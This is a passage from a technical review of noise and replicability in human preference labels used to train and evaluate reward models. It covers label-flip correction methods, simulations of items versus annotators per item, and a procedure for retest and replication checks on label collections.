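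Accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the resulting answers. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped labels according to features such as answer length and trained a one-billion-parameter language model with DPO. When 40 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback were flipped, the model's accuracy fell from 68 to 52 per cent, but its win rate against the starting model fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. On a version of Anthropic's data with starker contrasts between answers, accuracy fell from 99 to 59 per cent and the win rate from 87 to 27 per cent. They also cite a study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which ten percentage points more flips could cut the win rate by 30 per cent.

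### Methods for training on noisy labels

If a developer knows the flip rate, it is possible to remove the bias from the training loss, the penalty for predicting a label badly. Let L be the loss on the recorded label and L′ the loss if the label were reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues replace L with

[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

At a flip rate of 20 per cent, the formula is 1.33L − 0.33L′. It overcounts the correct label's loss when the label has not been flipped, and subtracts some of that loss when it has. The extra terms cancel on average over the flips, leaving the loss on the correct label.

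Other methods try to work without the exact flip rate or to identify the bad labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses whose values for a label and its opposite add up to a constant, so flipping labels at a uniform rate rescales the average loss without moving its minimum. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers and estimate them together with the reward. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses only the share of labels that the model fits best. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns very low probability.

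Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from its features. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the language model's own leaning during training to decide how far to reinforce a label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, leave out labels that conflict with those on similar texts. Each method depends on an assumption about the errors:

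| Method | Assumption | Example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Every pair has the same known flip rate, below one half | People err mostly on close calls |
| *On Symmetric Losses* | Every pair has the same flip rate, which may be unknown | People favour longer answers |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Wrong labels become a vanishing share as the dataset grows | A fifth of labels are always wrong |
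| *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* | The share of bad labels is known, and they fit the model badly | The bad labels follow a pattern that the model can learn |
| *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback* | A model trained on clean data would find flipped labels very improbable | People split 55 to 45 |
| Xu and colleagues | Measured features predict the flip rate | Annotators favour the longer answer, whichever it is |
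| Cho and colleagues | The model already leans the right way on most pairs | The model and its starting point share an error |
| Pan and colleagues | Correct labels agree with those on similar texts | Annotators misread a whole topic in the same way |

Xu and colleagues' method fails on the length example because the method's features include the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer. It can learn that people err more when lengths differ, but not that they err in favour of the longer answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback, the method was still 71 per cent accurate when 40 per cent of the labels were flipped, far more accurate than the alternatives. However, they generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method fits, after removing the pairs with the closest scores.

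Cho and colleagues tested random flips, which are the easiest kind. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, their model beat one trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels in 62 per cent of comparisons, compared with 27 to 57 per cent for five rival methods. The test has only 80 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The method responded very weakly to human disagreement on MultiPref, where several people labelled each pair. Its average weight on "tie" rose from 0.081 when they were unanimous to 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie.

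Estimates of how many labels are wrong also depend on assumptions. Pan and colleagues used a program to flag suspicious labels, and it flagged 39 per cent in Anthropic's dataset and 3.6 per cent in HelpSteer. They count 321,600 samples in Anthropic's data, exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the program rated each answer separately as good or bad. If so, it could flag a label as an error when a weak answer had correctly been preferred to a worse one. The 39 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many labels would change if people labelled the pairs again.

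A single set of labels isn't enough to determine the flip rate. If 68 per cent of labels favour A, the true preference for A may be 80 per cent with 20 per cent of labels flipped, or 68 per cent with none flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate that works best on held-out data, but those labels usually contain the same errors. A retest gives independent evidence. The 68 per cent agreement in the three-day retest fits fixed preferences with a flip rate of 20 per cent. The retest method doesn't work if people remember their answers, or if the error is a stable habit such as choosing the longer response.

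### From artificial swaps to real people

Wu suggests that real instability may approach the level at which the reward margin halves, because new participants matched Anthropic's stored labels 56 per cent of the time. But the experiment measured the effect of adding errors to labels that already had some. Collecting the labels again would replace one imperfect set with another, which needn't be any worse. Random flips at a rate of 33 per cent in each collection would also be enough to produce the 44 per cent mismatch, so the mismatch is not itself the flip rate.

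Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller than it is. Wu estimates from the 63 per cent agreement between researchers and annotators that 10 to 15 per cent of the original labels are wrong. If both groups erred equally often and independently, the error rate would be nearer 25 per cent. At that rate, measured accuracy falls by half a point for every point of real accuracy lost, so the measured drop of 0.9 points at 10 per cent corruption could reflect a real drop of nearly two points.

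The reward models were also small. Wu notes that companies typically use models with seven billion to more than 70 billion parameters, which might be less affected by noise in the labels or might learn subtler shortcuts that hide the noise.

Wu, Shen and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues each altered a single set of labels. A direct test would compare reward models trained on two separately collected sets of labels for the same pairs, and none of them did this. The layout experiment by Kern and colleagues comes closest, although it trained tweet classifiers rather than reward models. For offensive language, the models trained on the four layouts with separate screens agreed with each other more closely than the majority labels from those layouts did. Training seems to have averaged out much of the random disagreement, though the models were compared on different tweets from the labels and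 all started from the same BERT model. The model trained on single-screen labels still differed from the others, so the effect of the layout largely remained after training.

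## How many items and how many annotators: resampling and simulation

If each of N items gets K labels, the developer pays for N × K labels. A budget of 1,000 labels can cover 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers once each, 200 pairs five times each, or ten pairs 100 times each. Published advice on how to split the budget appears to conflict. A study of machine translation recommends one rating per item, while a study mostly of abusive text found advantages in collecting up to 100 per item.

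### Imitating a second collection

To choose a design, researchers simulate repeated collections by resampling a dataset that already has many labels per item. Running each design several times and counting how often the conclusion came out the same would be the most direct method, but few teams can afford it. Suppose researchers want to know whether 200 conversations with five labels each are enough to show which of two chatbots is safer. They draw 200 conversations at random and five of the labels for each, then record which chatbot looks safer. They repeat this several hundred times. The share of pairs of draws in which the same chatbot looks safer estimates how often a real second collection would agree with the first.

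If the dataset has too few labels for resampling, researchers can fit a statistical model to it and generate artificial labels. The model might give each comment its own average toxicity rating and spread of ratings, and both would vary across comments as they do in the real data.

Neither resampling nor simulation can supply opinions that were missing from the original pool of annotators. Researchers have also rarely checked the forecasts from these methods against new data. Wong and Paritosh did this for word pairs and found that their forecasts agreed with the new data, but they limited how many pairs each person could rate, which made the labels more independent than those in many datasets.

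### Single ratings of more documents

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied rankings of translation systems. The study used 181 English documents, each with 15 German or 13 Chinese translations. Three professional translators marked the errors in every translation, and a formula converted the type and severity of the errors into a score. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing some of these ratings.

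Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the share of ordered pairs of studies in which every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second. If system A is significantly better than system B in the first study, A must also rank above B in the second, though the second difference needn't be significant.

This is a demanding standard. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs. If a study found significant differences in 80 of them, and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of being confirmed, all 80 would be confirmed only 45 per cent of the time. The measure also has a weakness, because a study that finds no significant differences passes automatically. But Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen other measures, and all led to the same recommendations.

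For a fixed number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents. Riley and colleagues drew new documents for every simulated study in this comparison. Each translation had only three ratings, so two double-rated studies of the same documents would have shared many ratings and looked misleadingly similar. The result therefore applies to repeating a study with different documents.

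For German, stability was about twice as high when the same person rated all the translations of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without that restriction. If a strict rater scores every system, all the scores drop, so the strictness largely cancels out of the ranking. Preference comparisons have the same advantage because one person judges both answers.

Riley and colleagues warn that their recommendation may not suit non-experts or other tasks. They also compared only one rating with two, so the experiment can't show what happens with ten or a hundred.

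### A hundred responses per comment

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated much larger numbers of responses. They fitted their simulator to seven datasets, mostly tweets, comments and dialogues that people had rated for abuse. The simulator generated human ratings and the outputs of two AI models. Model A's outputs followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while Model B's average on each item was off by a random amount. Because Model A was better by design, the researchers could measure how many responses a significance test needed to detect the difference.

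Each model's score was its mean absolute error, the absolute difference between its average response to an item and the average human rating of that item, averaged over all items. When B's errors were limited to 0.1 in either direction, the best way to divide the smallest sufficient budget between items and responses per item was to collect 100 responses per item in six of the seven datasets.

Collecting many responses makes it easier to tell a good model from a bad one. Suppose people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good model reproduces their distribution exactly, and a bad model's ratings are 0.1 too high. With one human rating and one model response, the average distance between them is 0.34 for the good model and 0.35 for the bad one, because random variation is much larger than the difference between the models. With 100 of each, the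 average distance between the human and model means is 0.03 for the good model and 0.10 for the bad one.

For the toxicity dataset, a budget of 2,000 responses was sufficient, which covers 20 comments at 100 responses per comment. Twenty comments are enough in the simulator because Model B's errors follow the same pattern on every kind of comment. A real model may recognise insults well but veiled threats poorly, and a sample of 20 comments might include no veiled threats.

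In these simulations, the models also gave K responses per item, so part of the benefit of a larger K came from extra model outputs rather than extra human labels. A reward model normally returns the same score for the same answer, so it wouldn't get that part of the benefit.

Homan and colleagues also counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average. They concluded that this measure works better with more items and fewer responses per item, but their detailed results are less clear. With errors of up to 0.1, the best split for this measure was also 100 responses per item in six of the seven datasets.

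### What has to come out the same

Much of the conflict disappears once one specifies which result a second collection should reproduce. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score over many documents. If every label comes from a different annotator, the variance of an average is

item variance / N + rater variance / (N × K)

If both variances are 1 and the budget is 1,000 labels, one label on each of 1,000 items gives 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Five labels on each of 200 items give 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006. The second term is the same in both designs because it depends only on the total number of labels. The first term is larger in the second design because the extra labels per item leave fewer labels for new items.

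If the second collection uses the same items, the first term drops out. Both designs then have a variance of 0.001, so the average replicates equally well under either.

A developer who needs a dependable label for each item can use more annotators per item, which helps when opinion leans to one side. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators favour the same side on every item. With one annotator per item, two independent rounds of labelling would give the same label for 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of items. With five, the majority vote would match that side 84 per cent of the time, so the two rounds would agree on about 73 per cent of items. For items on which annotators are evenly split, agreement would stay at 50 per cent.

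Two models can be compared by accuracy without dependable labels. When the models disagree on an item, a single label has a 70 per cent chance of favouring the model that matches the majority view and a 30 per cent chance of favouring the other, which gives the first model an average lead of 0.4 per disputed item. Taking the majority of five labels increases this lead to 0.67. But the chance of detecting the better model depends roughly on the lead multiplied by the square root of the number of items. This product is 12.6 for 1,000 items with one label each and 9.5 for 200 items with five labels each. The five-label design would need about 1,760 labels to match the single-label design with 1,000.

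The table applies the same assumptions to a third design:

| Design | Variance of the overall average | Majority labels that match in a second collection | Power to compare two models, relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 label each | 0.002 | 58% | 100 |
| 200 items, 5 labels each | 0.006 | 73% | 75 |
| 67 items, 15 labels each | 0.016 | 90% | 58 |

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, to find out which of two models sorts items into two classes more accurately, it is best to label more items once each rather than fewer items several times.

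The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) mostly agree with this. In one test, the weaker model's answers were 30 per cent noise. On the Google safety conversations, accuracy revealed the difference between the models with 1,000 labels, one per conversation. Total variation, which compares the full split of opinion on each item, needed only 500 labels in total, but 80 per conversation. The exception was a set of tweets about jobs, sorted into 12 possible categories, for which accuracy worked best with 100 labels per tweet.

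A design with 500 labels and 80 per conversation covers about six conversations, so it has the same weakness as the 20 toxic comments. The best number of labels per conversation also depends on how one defines reliability. Eighty labels per conversation gave the lowest p-value, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval for the same measure at the same budget. A developer who wants to estimate the size of a difference may therefore need far fewer labels per item than one who only wants to show that one exists.

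Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten. This advice suits benchmarks meant to capture the range of opinion. For benchmarks that measure accuracy against a majority vote, they recommend adding items instead.

### When one person labels many items

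The variance formula assumed a new annotator for every label. In practice, annotators label many items and bring the same habits to all of them. Suppose the rater variance of 1 consists of 0.2 from how strict people generally are and 0.8 from reactions to particular items. If R annotators share the work equally, the variance of the average is

item variance / N + strictness variance / R + remaining variance / (N × K)

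With 1,000 items, one label each and 1,000 annotators, this is still 0.002. If ten people label 100 items each, it is 0.001 + 0.02 + 0.0008, or about 0.022, eleven times as much. Adding items wouldn't reduce the 0.02 if the same ten people labeled them. A researcher who treated the 1,000 labels as independent would calculate 0.002 and expect a second group of ten people to produce an average much closer to the first than it probably would be. If the original ten people returned, they would be about as strict as before, so their two averages could be close to each other but far from the general public's.

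Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters by resampling the safety conversations in two ways. In the first, they drew new annotators for each conversation, so strict and lenient people averaged out. In the second, they drew one group of annotators and used its labels for every selected conversation, so a strict annotator affected the whole sample. The toxicity dataset had different annotators for each batch of 20 comments, so for the second method they drew whole batches and used the same annotators throughout each one.

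The table gives the smallest budget that revealed the weaker model when 30 per cent of its responses had been randomly altered, with the best number of labels per item in brackets:

| Dataset and measure | Annotators drawn separately for each item | Same annotators across items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conversations, mean absolute error | 1,000 labels (40) | 1,000 labels (100) |
| Safety conversations, accuracy | 5,000 labels (40) | 5,000 labels (40) |
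| Toxic comments, mean absolute error | 500 labels (9) | 1,000 labels (20) |
| Toxic comments, accuracy | 500 labels (1) | 2,500 labels (1) |

For mean absolute error, the best number of labels per item rose from 40 to 100 on the safety conversations and from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments. For accuracy, it didn't change on either dataset, although the toxic comments required five times as many labels in total. The safety conversations required the same total for accuracy, but the evidence was weaker, with the p-value rising from 0.019 to 0.045.

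The exact increases are uncertain because the researchers tested every value of K up to ten and then only multiples of 20, up to 100. For the increase from 9 to 20, this means they did not test any value from 11 to 19. When they altered only 20 per cent of the weaker model's responses, the best K rose much less, from 80 to 100 in one dataset and from 8 to 10 in the other, but the required budget became two and a half times as large in both.

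The rise to 100 doesn't necessarily mean that each conversation needs 100 labels. In the second method, every annotator in the group labels every selected conversation, so K is both the number of labels per conversation and the total number of annotators. A developer can instead assign different people to different conversations, which adds annotators without adding labels per conversation.

Pandita and colleagues suggest that the low values for toxicity may be an artefact of the small number of annotators. Only five people rated each comment, so drawing 20 labels means drawing the same five opinions repeatedly. When the researchers cut the safety dataset to five annotators, its results became similar to those for toxicity.

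The first row for accuracy also disagrees with *Forest vs Tree*, which found that 1,000 single labels were enough for the safety conversations. The two studies generated both the labels and the weaker model's errors differently, so it is unclear which result newly collected labels would match.

In the translation study, spreading the work evenly over more raters made simulated studies more stable for German, but the Chinese ones were more stable when a few raters rated most of the documents. The Chinese raters agreed more closely on the overall ranking than the German raters did, despite disagreeing more about individual documents. Spreading the work should help when raters' habits differ. If they would all reach the same ranking given enough documents, it matters less who they are, and having each one rate more documents reduces the noise.

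The instrument also introduces shared error, which adding items or annotators will not average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem for language models taking MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Items accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, so the method added new items first and varied the prompt wording only after all 200 had been used. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with a single wording. People's labels have different sources of variance, but a developer could likewise run a small pilot to find whether items, annotators or layouts contribute most.

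### Splitting a training budget

The simulations above concern test sets, which are used to compare models. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has labelled, so its training data needs to cover many kinds of prompt. Five labels on one question about burying a geocache do little to help it score medical advice. This favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item, and Homan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same for training data in general.

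If the developer does buy several labels per pair, training on them separately is better than reducing them to a majority vote. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves for a simplified class of models that, with m labels per item, using majority votes instead of separate labels increases the variance of the estimate by a factor of about √m. Very roughly, nine labels reduced to a majority are as informative as three separate ones. A majority of many votes nearly always favours the more popular answer, so it gives little information about whether people split 70 to 30 or 95 to 5.

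Majority labels also exaggerate the strength of preferences. If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A, the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry model. A majority of five votes favours A 84 per cent of the time, so a reward model fitted to these majority labels will learn a gap of 1.64.

In the same simplified setting, the precision of a model trained on separate labels depends only on the total number of labels, whether they are spread over many items or a few. But labeling a wider range of items is safer, because real reward models don't meet the theory's assumptions and the developer doesn't know in advance which features of an answer matter.

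With a large enough budget, however, fewer but more accurate labels can be better than many less accurate ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned language models on five yes-or-no classification tasks, with accurate labels priced at $1 and less accurate ones at 10 cents. It was best to buy only cheap labels with $64 or less and only accurate ones above $1,024. In between, a mixture often worked better. Combining labels from several annotators also produces a more expensive, more accurate label, so repeat labels might become worthwhile once a developer has covered enough items. But the study didn't create its accurate labels by combining votes, and it didn't use preference data.

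*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that it was better to label pairs with close predicted scores and to spend more of the budget in early rounds of training, but its labels came from a simulated annotator. People are least consistent on close calls, so single human labels on these pairs would be especially noisy, and the advantage of choosing them might shrink.

A developer can also collect more answers to each prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tested this for reward-model test sets, again with simulated annotators. With the total number of comparisons fixed, using more answers per prompt made test accuracy better at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, though the benefit soon diminished when that total was small. Using more answers per prompt had no significant advantage when the reward model was used for reinforcement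 learning.

None of these studies compared reward models trained on many human preference pairs labelled once with models trained on fewer pairs labelled several times. MultiPref would allow this comparison because it has four labels per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, randomly chose one of the four labels for each pair to imitate ordinary RLHF data. A researcher could train one reward model on data sampled this way and another on all four labels for a random quarter of the pairs, so that both used about the same number of labels. Repeating this with several fresh draws, and testing every model on the same unseen pairs, would show which design ranks responses more accurately and which produces rankings that vary less between draws.

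## Running a replication check on a label collection

Retests are very rare in language research. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive reported a retest. They also interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, one of whom said of retesting, "I don't know that that's ever been done." A developer running a check therefore has no standard procedure to follow, but can put together most of one from existing studies.

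### Deciding what has to replicate

Suppose a developer is about to collect 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, with one label each. The developer should first write down which result must replicate, because this determines what to repeat.

If individual labels matter, for example because a personalised reward model will learn one user's taste, the developer has to ask the same people again. To check majority labels, the developer needs several labels per pair from each of two separate groups. Checking a ranking of chatbots requires new annotators, and also new prompts if the ranking is meant to hold for prompts in general. To test whether a trained model's behaviour replicates, the developer can train one reward model on each set of labels and count how often the two rank unseen pairs differently. The baseline is how often models trained on the same labels from different random starts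 disagree.

### Hiding the repeats

Repeats should look like ordinary work, so the developer draws pairs at random from those an annotator has already labelled and adds them to a later session without saying so. Harvey and colleagues note that nobody has settled how long to wait. A few days seems a sensible minimum for people to forget their answers. Using two intervals, such as three days and three weeks, also helps. If agreement is 80 per cent at the shorter interval and 70 per cent at the longer one, memory may be inflating the first figure, or people's views may be changing.

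*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order of the responses in every repeat. That works for similarity ratings, but for preferences it is better to swap the sides in a random half of the repeats. An annotator who always clicks on the left will match their first answer whenever the sides stay the same, but never when they are swapped. A few such annotators would be hard to distinguish from inconsistent ones if every repeat were swapped. Using both kinds of repeat exposes the habit as a gap between the two match rates. A match rate well below 50 per cent on the swapped repeats is another sign of it, because guessing between two answers gives about 50 per cent.

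Rechecking only the pairs that annotators disagreed about makes the labels look less stable than they are. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, and their scores changed most on the texts where their original scores had been furthest apart. Some of this would happen by chance, since a large disagreement often includes an unusually high or low score that the person is unlikely to repeat. For preferences, suppose that half the pairs have a clear answer and everyone guesses on the rest. Retest agreement is then 75 per cent over all pairs, but only 50 per cent on pairs that two annotators disagreed about, because all of those come from the guessed half.

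A few items with an obvious answer are also worth including. The similarity study used pairs of identical responses, which should get a tie in a preference task. An annotator who strongly prefers one of the two is probably not reading them.

### How many repeats

For a retest agreement of r, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about

margin = 1.96 × √[r(1 − r) × D / n], where D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

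Here n is the number of repeats, m is the number from each annotator, and ρ is the correlation between one annotator's results. D is 1 if the repeats are independent. It rises when some people are more consistent than others, because ten repeats from one person then provide less information than single repeats from ten people.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 68 per cent of 75 repeats favoured the same response, which gives a margin of 11 points if the repeats were independent. A margin of three points would take about 930 independent repeats. If each annotator supplies ten and ρ is 0.1, D is 1.9 and the number rises to about 1,770. The table shows what this means for a budget of 10,000 labels:

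| Margin at 68% agreement | Independent repeats | Repeats at ten per annotator | Annotators | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 84 | 160 | 16 | 1.6% |
| ±5 points | 335 | 640 | 64 | 6.4% |
| ±3 points | 930 | 1,770 | 177 | 17.7% |

A three-point margin requires 1,770 repeats, which leaves 8,230 labels for new pairs if the budget is fixed. At one to ten dollars per judgment, the repeats would cost between $1,770 and $17,700. A five-point margin is probably precise enough for most purposes, and it costs less than some teams already spend on attention checks. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), for example, attention checks made up 10 per cent of the items.

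The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot should estimate it. If it were 0.3, a three-point margin would take about 3,440 repeats. At a correlation of 0.1, the developer also needs at least 93 annotators for a three-point margin, however many repeats each one does. With fewer, the check can still measure how consistent those annotators are, but not how consistent their replacements would be.

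### A second wave and a second instrument

The developer also needs a second wave of new annotators to label some of the same pairs independently. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a project on reward models for music, annotators relabelled all 500 test comparisons. Their labels matched the originals about 75 per cent of the time, both for musical quality and for how well the music fitted the request. Votes on training comparisons that several people had labelled matched 69 and 72 per cent of the time. Because the two sets of figures come from different comparisons, they can't show whether the second wave agreed with the first as well as annotators in the first wave agreed with each other.

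To find that out, the developer needs at least two labels per pair in each wave. For 500 pairs, this means 500 extra labels in the first wave and 1,000 in the second. The developer can then calculate the normalised cross-replication reliability. The second wave should change as little else as possible, because if the vendor, the instructions and the season all change, any of them could have caused a difference in the labels.

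Annotators must also work separately, because people in a shared session can influence each other, and agreement that depends on the session may disappear when other people do the labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of at least 0.98 when people labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other. It recommends shared online sessions, which would be a mistake for a replication check.

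If the instrument stays the same, neither repeats nor a second wave will show whether it affects the labels. For AI judges, Reiter and colleagues follow a 2026 task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which recommends testing plausible alternative designs. A developer can do the same with people by randomly assigning half of the second-wave annotators to another wording or layout, ideally one the project could easily have used from the start. With two labels per pair under each instrument, this adds 1,000 labels. Including the 640 repeats, the full check adds 3,140 labels to the original 10,000, an increase of 31 per cent.

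### Setting thresholds before the results arrive

Fixing the agreement threshold in advance prevents a developer from seeing a result of, say, 68 per cent and then finding a reason to call it good enough. A single cut-off for kappa is a poor choice of threshold, because kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 per cent of the pairs, but kappa was zero, so they would have failed any positive threshold.

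One way to choose a retest threshold is to work out what inconsistency costs. Suppose that everyone wavers equally on every pair. The theoretical bound for randomly flipped labels then implies that, compared with perfectly consistent annotators, the developer needs this many times as many labels:

1 / (2r − 1)

Compared with error-free labels, a developer needs 1.25 times as many labels when retest agreement is 90 per cent, 2 times as many at 75 per cent and 2.8 times as many at 68 per cent. A developer willing to pay for twice as many labels would set the minimum retest agreement at 75 per cent. These figures are only a guide because they come from a simplified model that assumes errors are random.

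The rule should also account for the margin of error. A result of 68 per cent with a margin of five points fails the 75 per cent threshold. With a margin of 11 points, the result is inconclusive, and the developer should collect more repeats.

Wong and colleagues suggest using a block bootstrap, which resamples groups of related labels together, to estimate the uncertainty in agreement between waves. Markiewicz and colleagues did something similar for their retest, resampling whole texts 10,000 times so that labels of the same text stayed together. Resampling texts shows how much the result depends on which texts the researchers picked. A developer would have to resample annotators as well to see how much it depends on which people the researchers hired.

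### Reading the results together

Retest agreement is the best starting point because it limits how much different people can be expected to agree. Let p be the chance that a person picks answer A. If people answer independently each time, then for any pair

retest agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p across people

If retest agreement and agreement between people are both 68 per cent, everyone has much the same leaning but answers inconsistently, so there is no evidence of different tastes. If retest agreement is 80 per cent and agreement between people is 62 per cent, the 18-point gap comes from lasting differences between people. Memory can widen this gap, because people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, which raises only retest agreement.

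| Result | Likely cause | Test to confirm it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low retest agreement | Close calls, no opinion or carelessness | Repeat some clear and some close pairs several times, with a "no opinion" option | Add a tie option and record strength if the pairs are close; screen for attention if people fail clear pairs |
| High retest agreement, but low agreement between people | Different tastes, or different readings of the question | Ask annotators what they took the question to mean, then define it and ask again | Keep the distribution of answers for tastes; rewrite the instructions for readings |
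| Agreement within waves, but not between them | A different pool, different training by the vendor, or a change over time | Ask some of the first annotators again, and have the first vendor recruit a new group | Recruit from the intended population, standardise training, or date the labels and refresh them |
| Labels change only under the new wording | The wordings ask different things, or people build their view from the wording | Give the same people both wordings in random order and interview those who change | Use the wording closest to the intended use, or average over several if none is better |

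A retest can separate lasting differences between labelers, whatever their cause, from random error. Harvey and colleagues recommend using retests to distinguish subjective tasks from ambiguous instructions, but a retest can't do this alone. People who consistently read "helpful" in different ways will repeat their earlier labels, just as people with different tastes will.

It matters what the developer assumes caused the low agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers blamed low agreement on annotator error and refused to pay many of the annotators. If the cause was ambiguous instructions, new annotators would face the same problem.

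Very high retest agreement should also be checked. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then repeated the work months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Shvets suggests that supposedly human labels may come from a language model if they are as stable as the boundaries. Evidence from one expert is too little to make this a reliable test, but if an annotator gives the same answer on nearly every close call after three weeks, the developer should ask whether the annotator is using a chatbot.

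### Choosing a remedy

Clearer instructions can greatly increase agreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise, and the researchers refined the guidelines between practice sets. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.018 on the first set to 0.454 on the third. The sharpest rise followed a new rule that limited the task to controversial content, so the narrower task may explain some of the gain, and practice probably helped too. With preference labels, though, detailed instructions can hide real differences of taste by leading annotators to agree with whoever wrote the instructions.

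A tie option takes almost no effort to add, and survey research shows that people's answers shift when they can decline to choose. Harvey and colleagues also recommend an option for items that contain too little information to judge, though they didn't test it. "Equally good", "no opinion" and "not enough information" call for different responses from the developer, so they should be separate buttons. Tired annotators may overuse any of them. The developer can check for this by including some ties among the repeated items, and should report the number of ties.

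Recording the strength of each preference also takes little extra work. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared ratings of text and audio, recommends keeping continuous ratings where possible to preserve this information. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also gave weak evidence that strong preferences are more repeatable. But people may differ in what they mean by "much better" and "slightly better", and training only on strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, discards most of the labels, including the close calls that a reward model can learn the most from.

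Paying for more annotators per pair reduces random error at a predictable cost. *Same Words, Different Judgments* puts the reliability of a single text rating at 0.241. It estimates that moderate reliability takes three or four raters per item, and that good reliability multiplies the cost by about nine. The Spearman-Brown formula gives similar results, with a reliability of 0.56 for four raters and 0.74 for nine. Adding raters won't remove habits they share, such as favouring longer answers, and it leaves less money for new items.

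Ghafouri and colleagues propose, but did not test, giving more weight to annotators who pass more consistency checks:

total loss = Σ (annotator's reliability × loss on that annotator's labels)

Ten repeats are too few to measure an individual annotator's retest agreement precisely. If the true figure is 68 per cent, the measured one will typically be off by about 15 points. Weighting annotators by retest agreement also favours any stable habit, so someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would get the highest possible weight.

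Excluding annotators has the same problems in a more severe form. If every annotator had a true match rate of 68 per cent, a rule that removed anyone who matched on five or fewer of ten repeats would still exclude 19 per cent of them by chance. Exclusion can also change the labels, as the flipped harm verdicts in PluriHarms suggest. It is easier to justify when someone fails items with an obvious answer. In *PlaylistEval*, researchers discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed a trivial question, although such a strict rule will also exclude some careful people who make a single mistake. In the study of unstated premises, researchers dropped an annotator whose work deteriorated towards the end of each set, but acknowledged that it is hard to tell error from legitimate variation. Publishing the results with and without the excluded people would let readers judge how much the exclusions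 mattered.

The developer can also keep every answer instead of only the majority one. Inel and colleagues found several tasks on which individual annotators often disagreed but the overall split was similar each time, so the split can be a reliable label. Measuring it takes many annotators, though. With five labels, a 70 to 30 split has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points. Annotators who waver or answer carelessly also pull the split towards 50 to 50, which can make a population look more divided than it is. Retest results show how much of the disagreement is lasting.

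It makes sense to start with the tie option and the strength scale, which are easy to add and which the developer can ignore later. Weighting and exclusion should come last because they change whose judgments count. After any change, the developer has to rerun the check on fresh pairs, since instructions tuned on one set may work only for that set.

### What the documentation should report

Inel and colleagues list four existing schemes for documenting datasets: data statements, which describe the people behind a language dataset; datasheets, modelled on those for electronic components; CrowdWorkSheets, which cover annotation decisions; and data cards, which record a dataset's origin and intended uses. They propose adding a scorecard of reliability and replication results.

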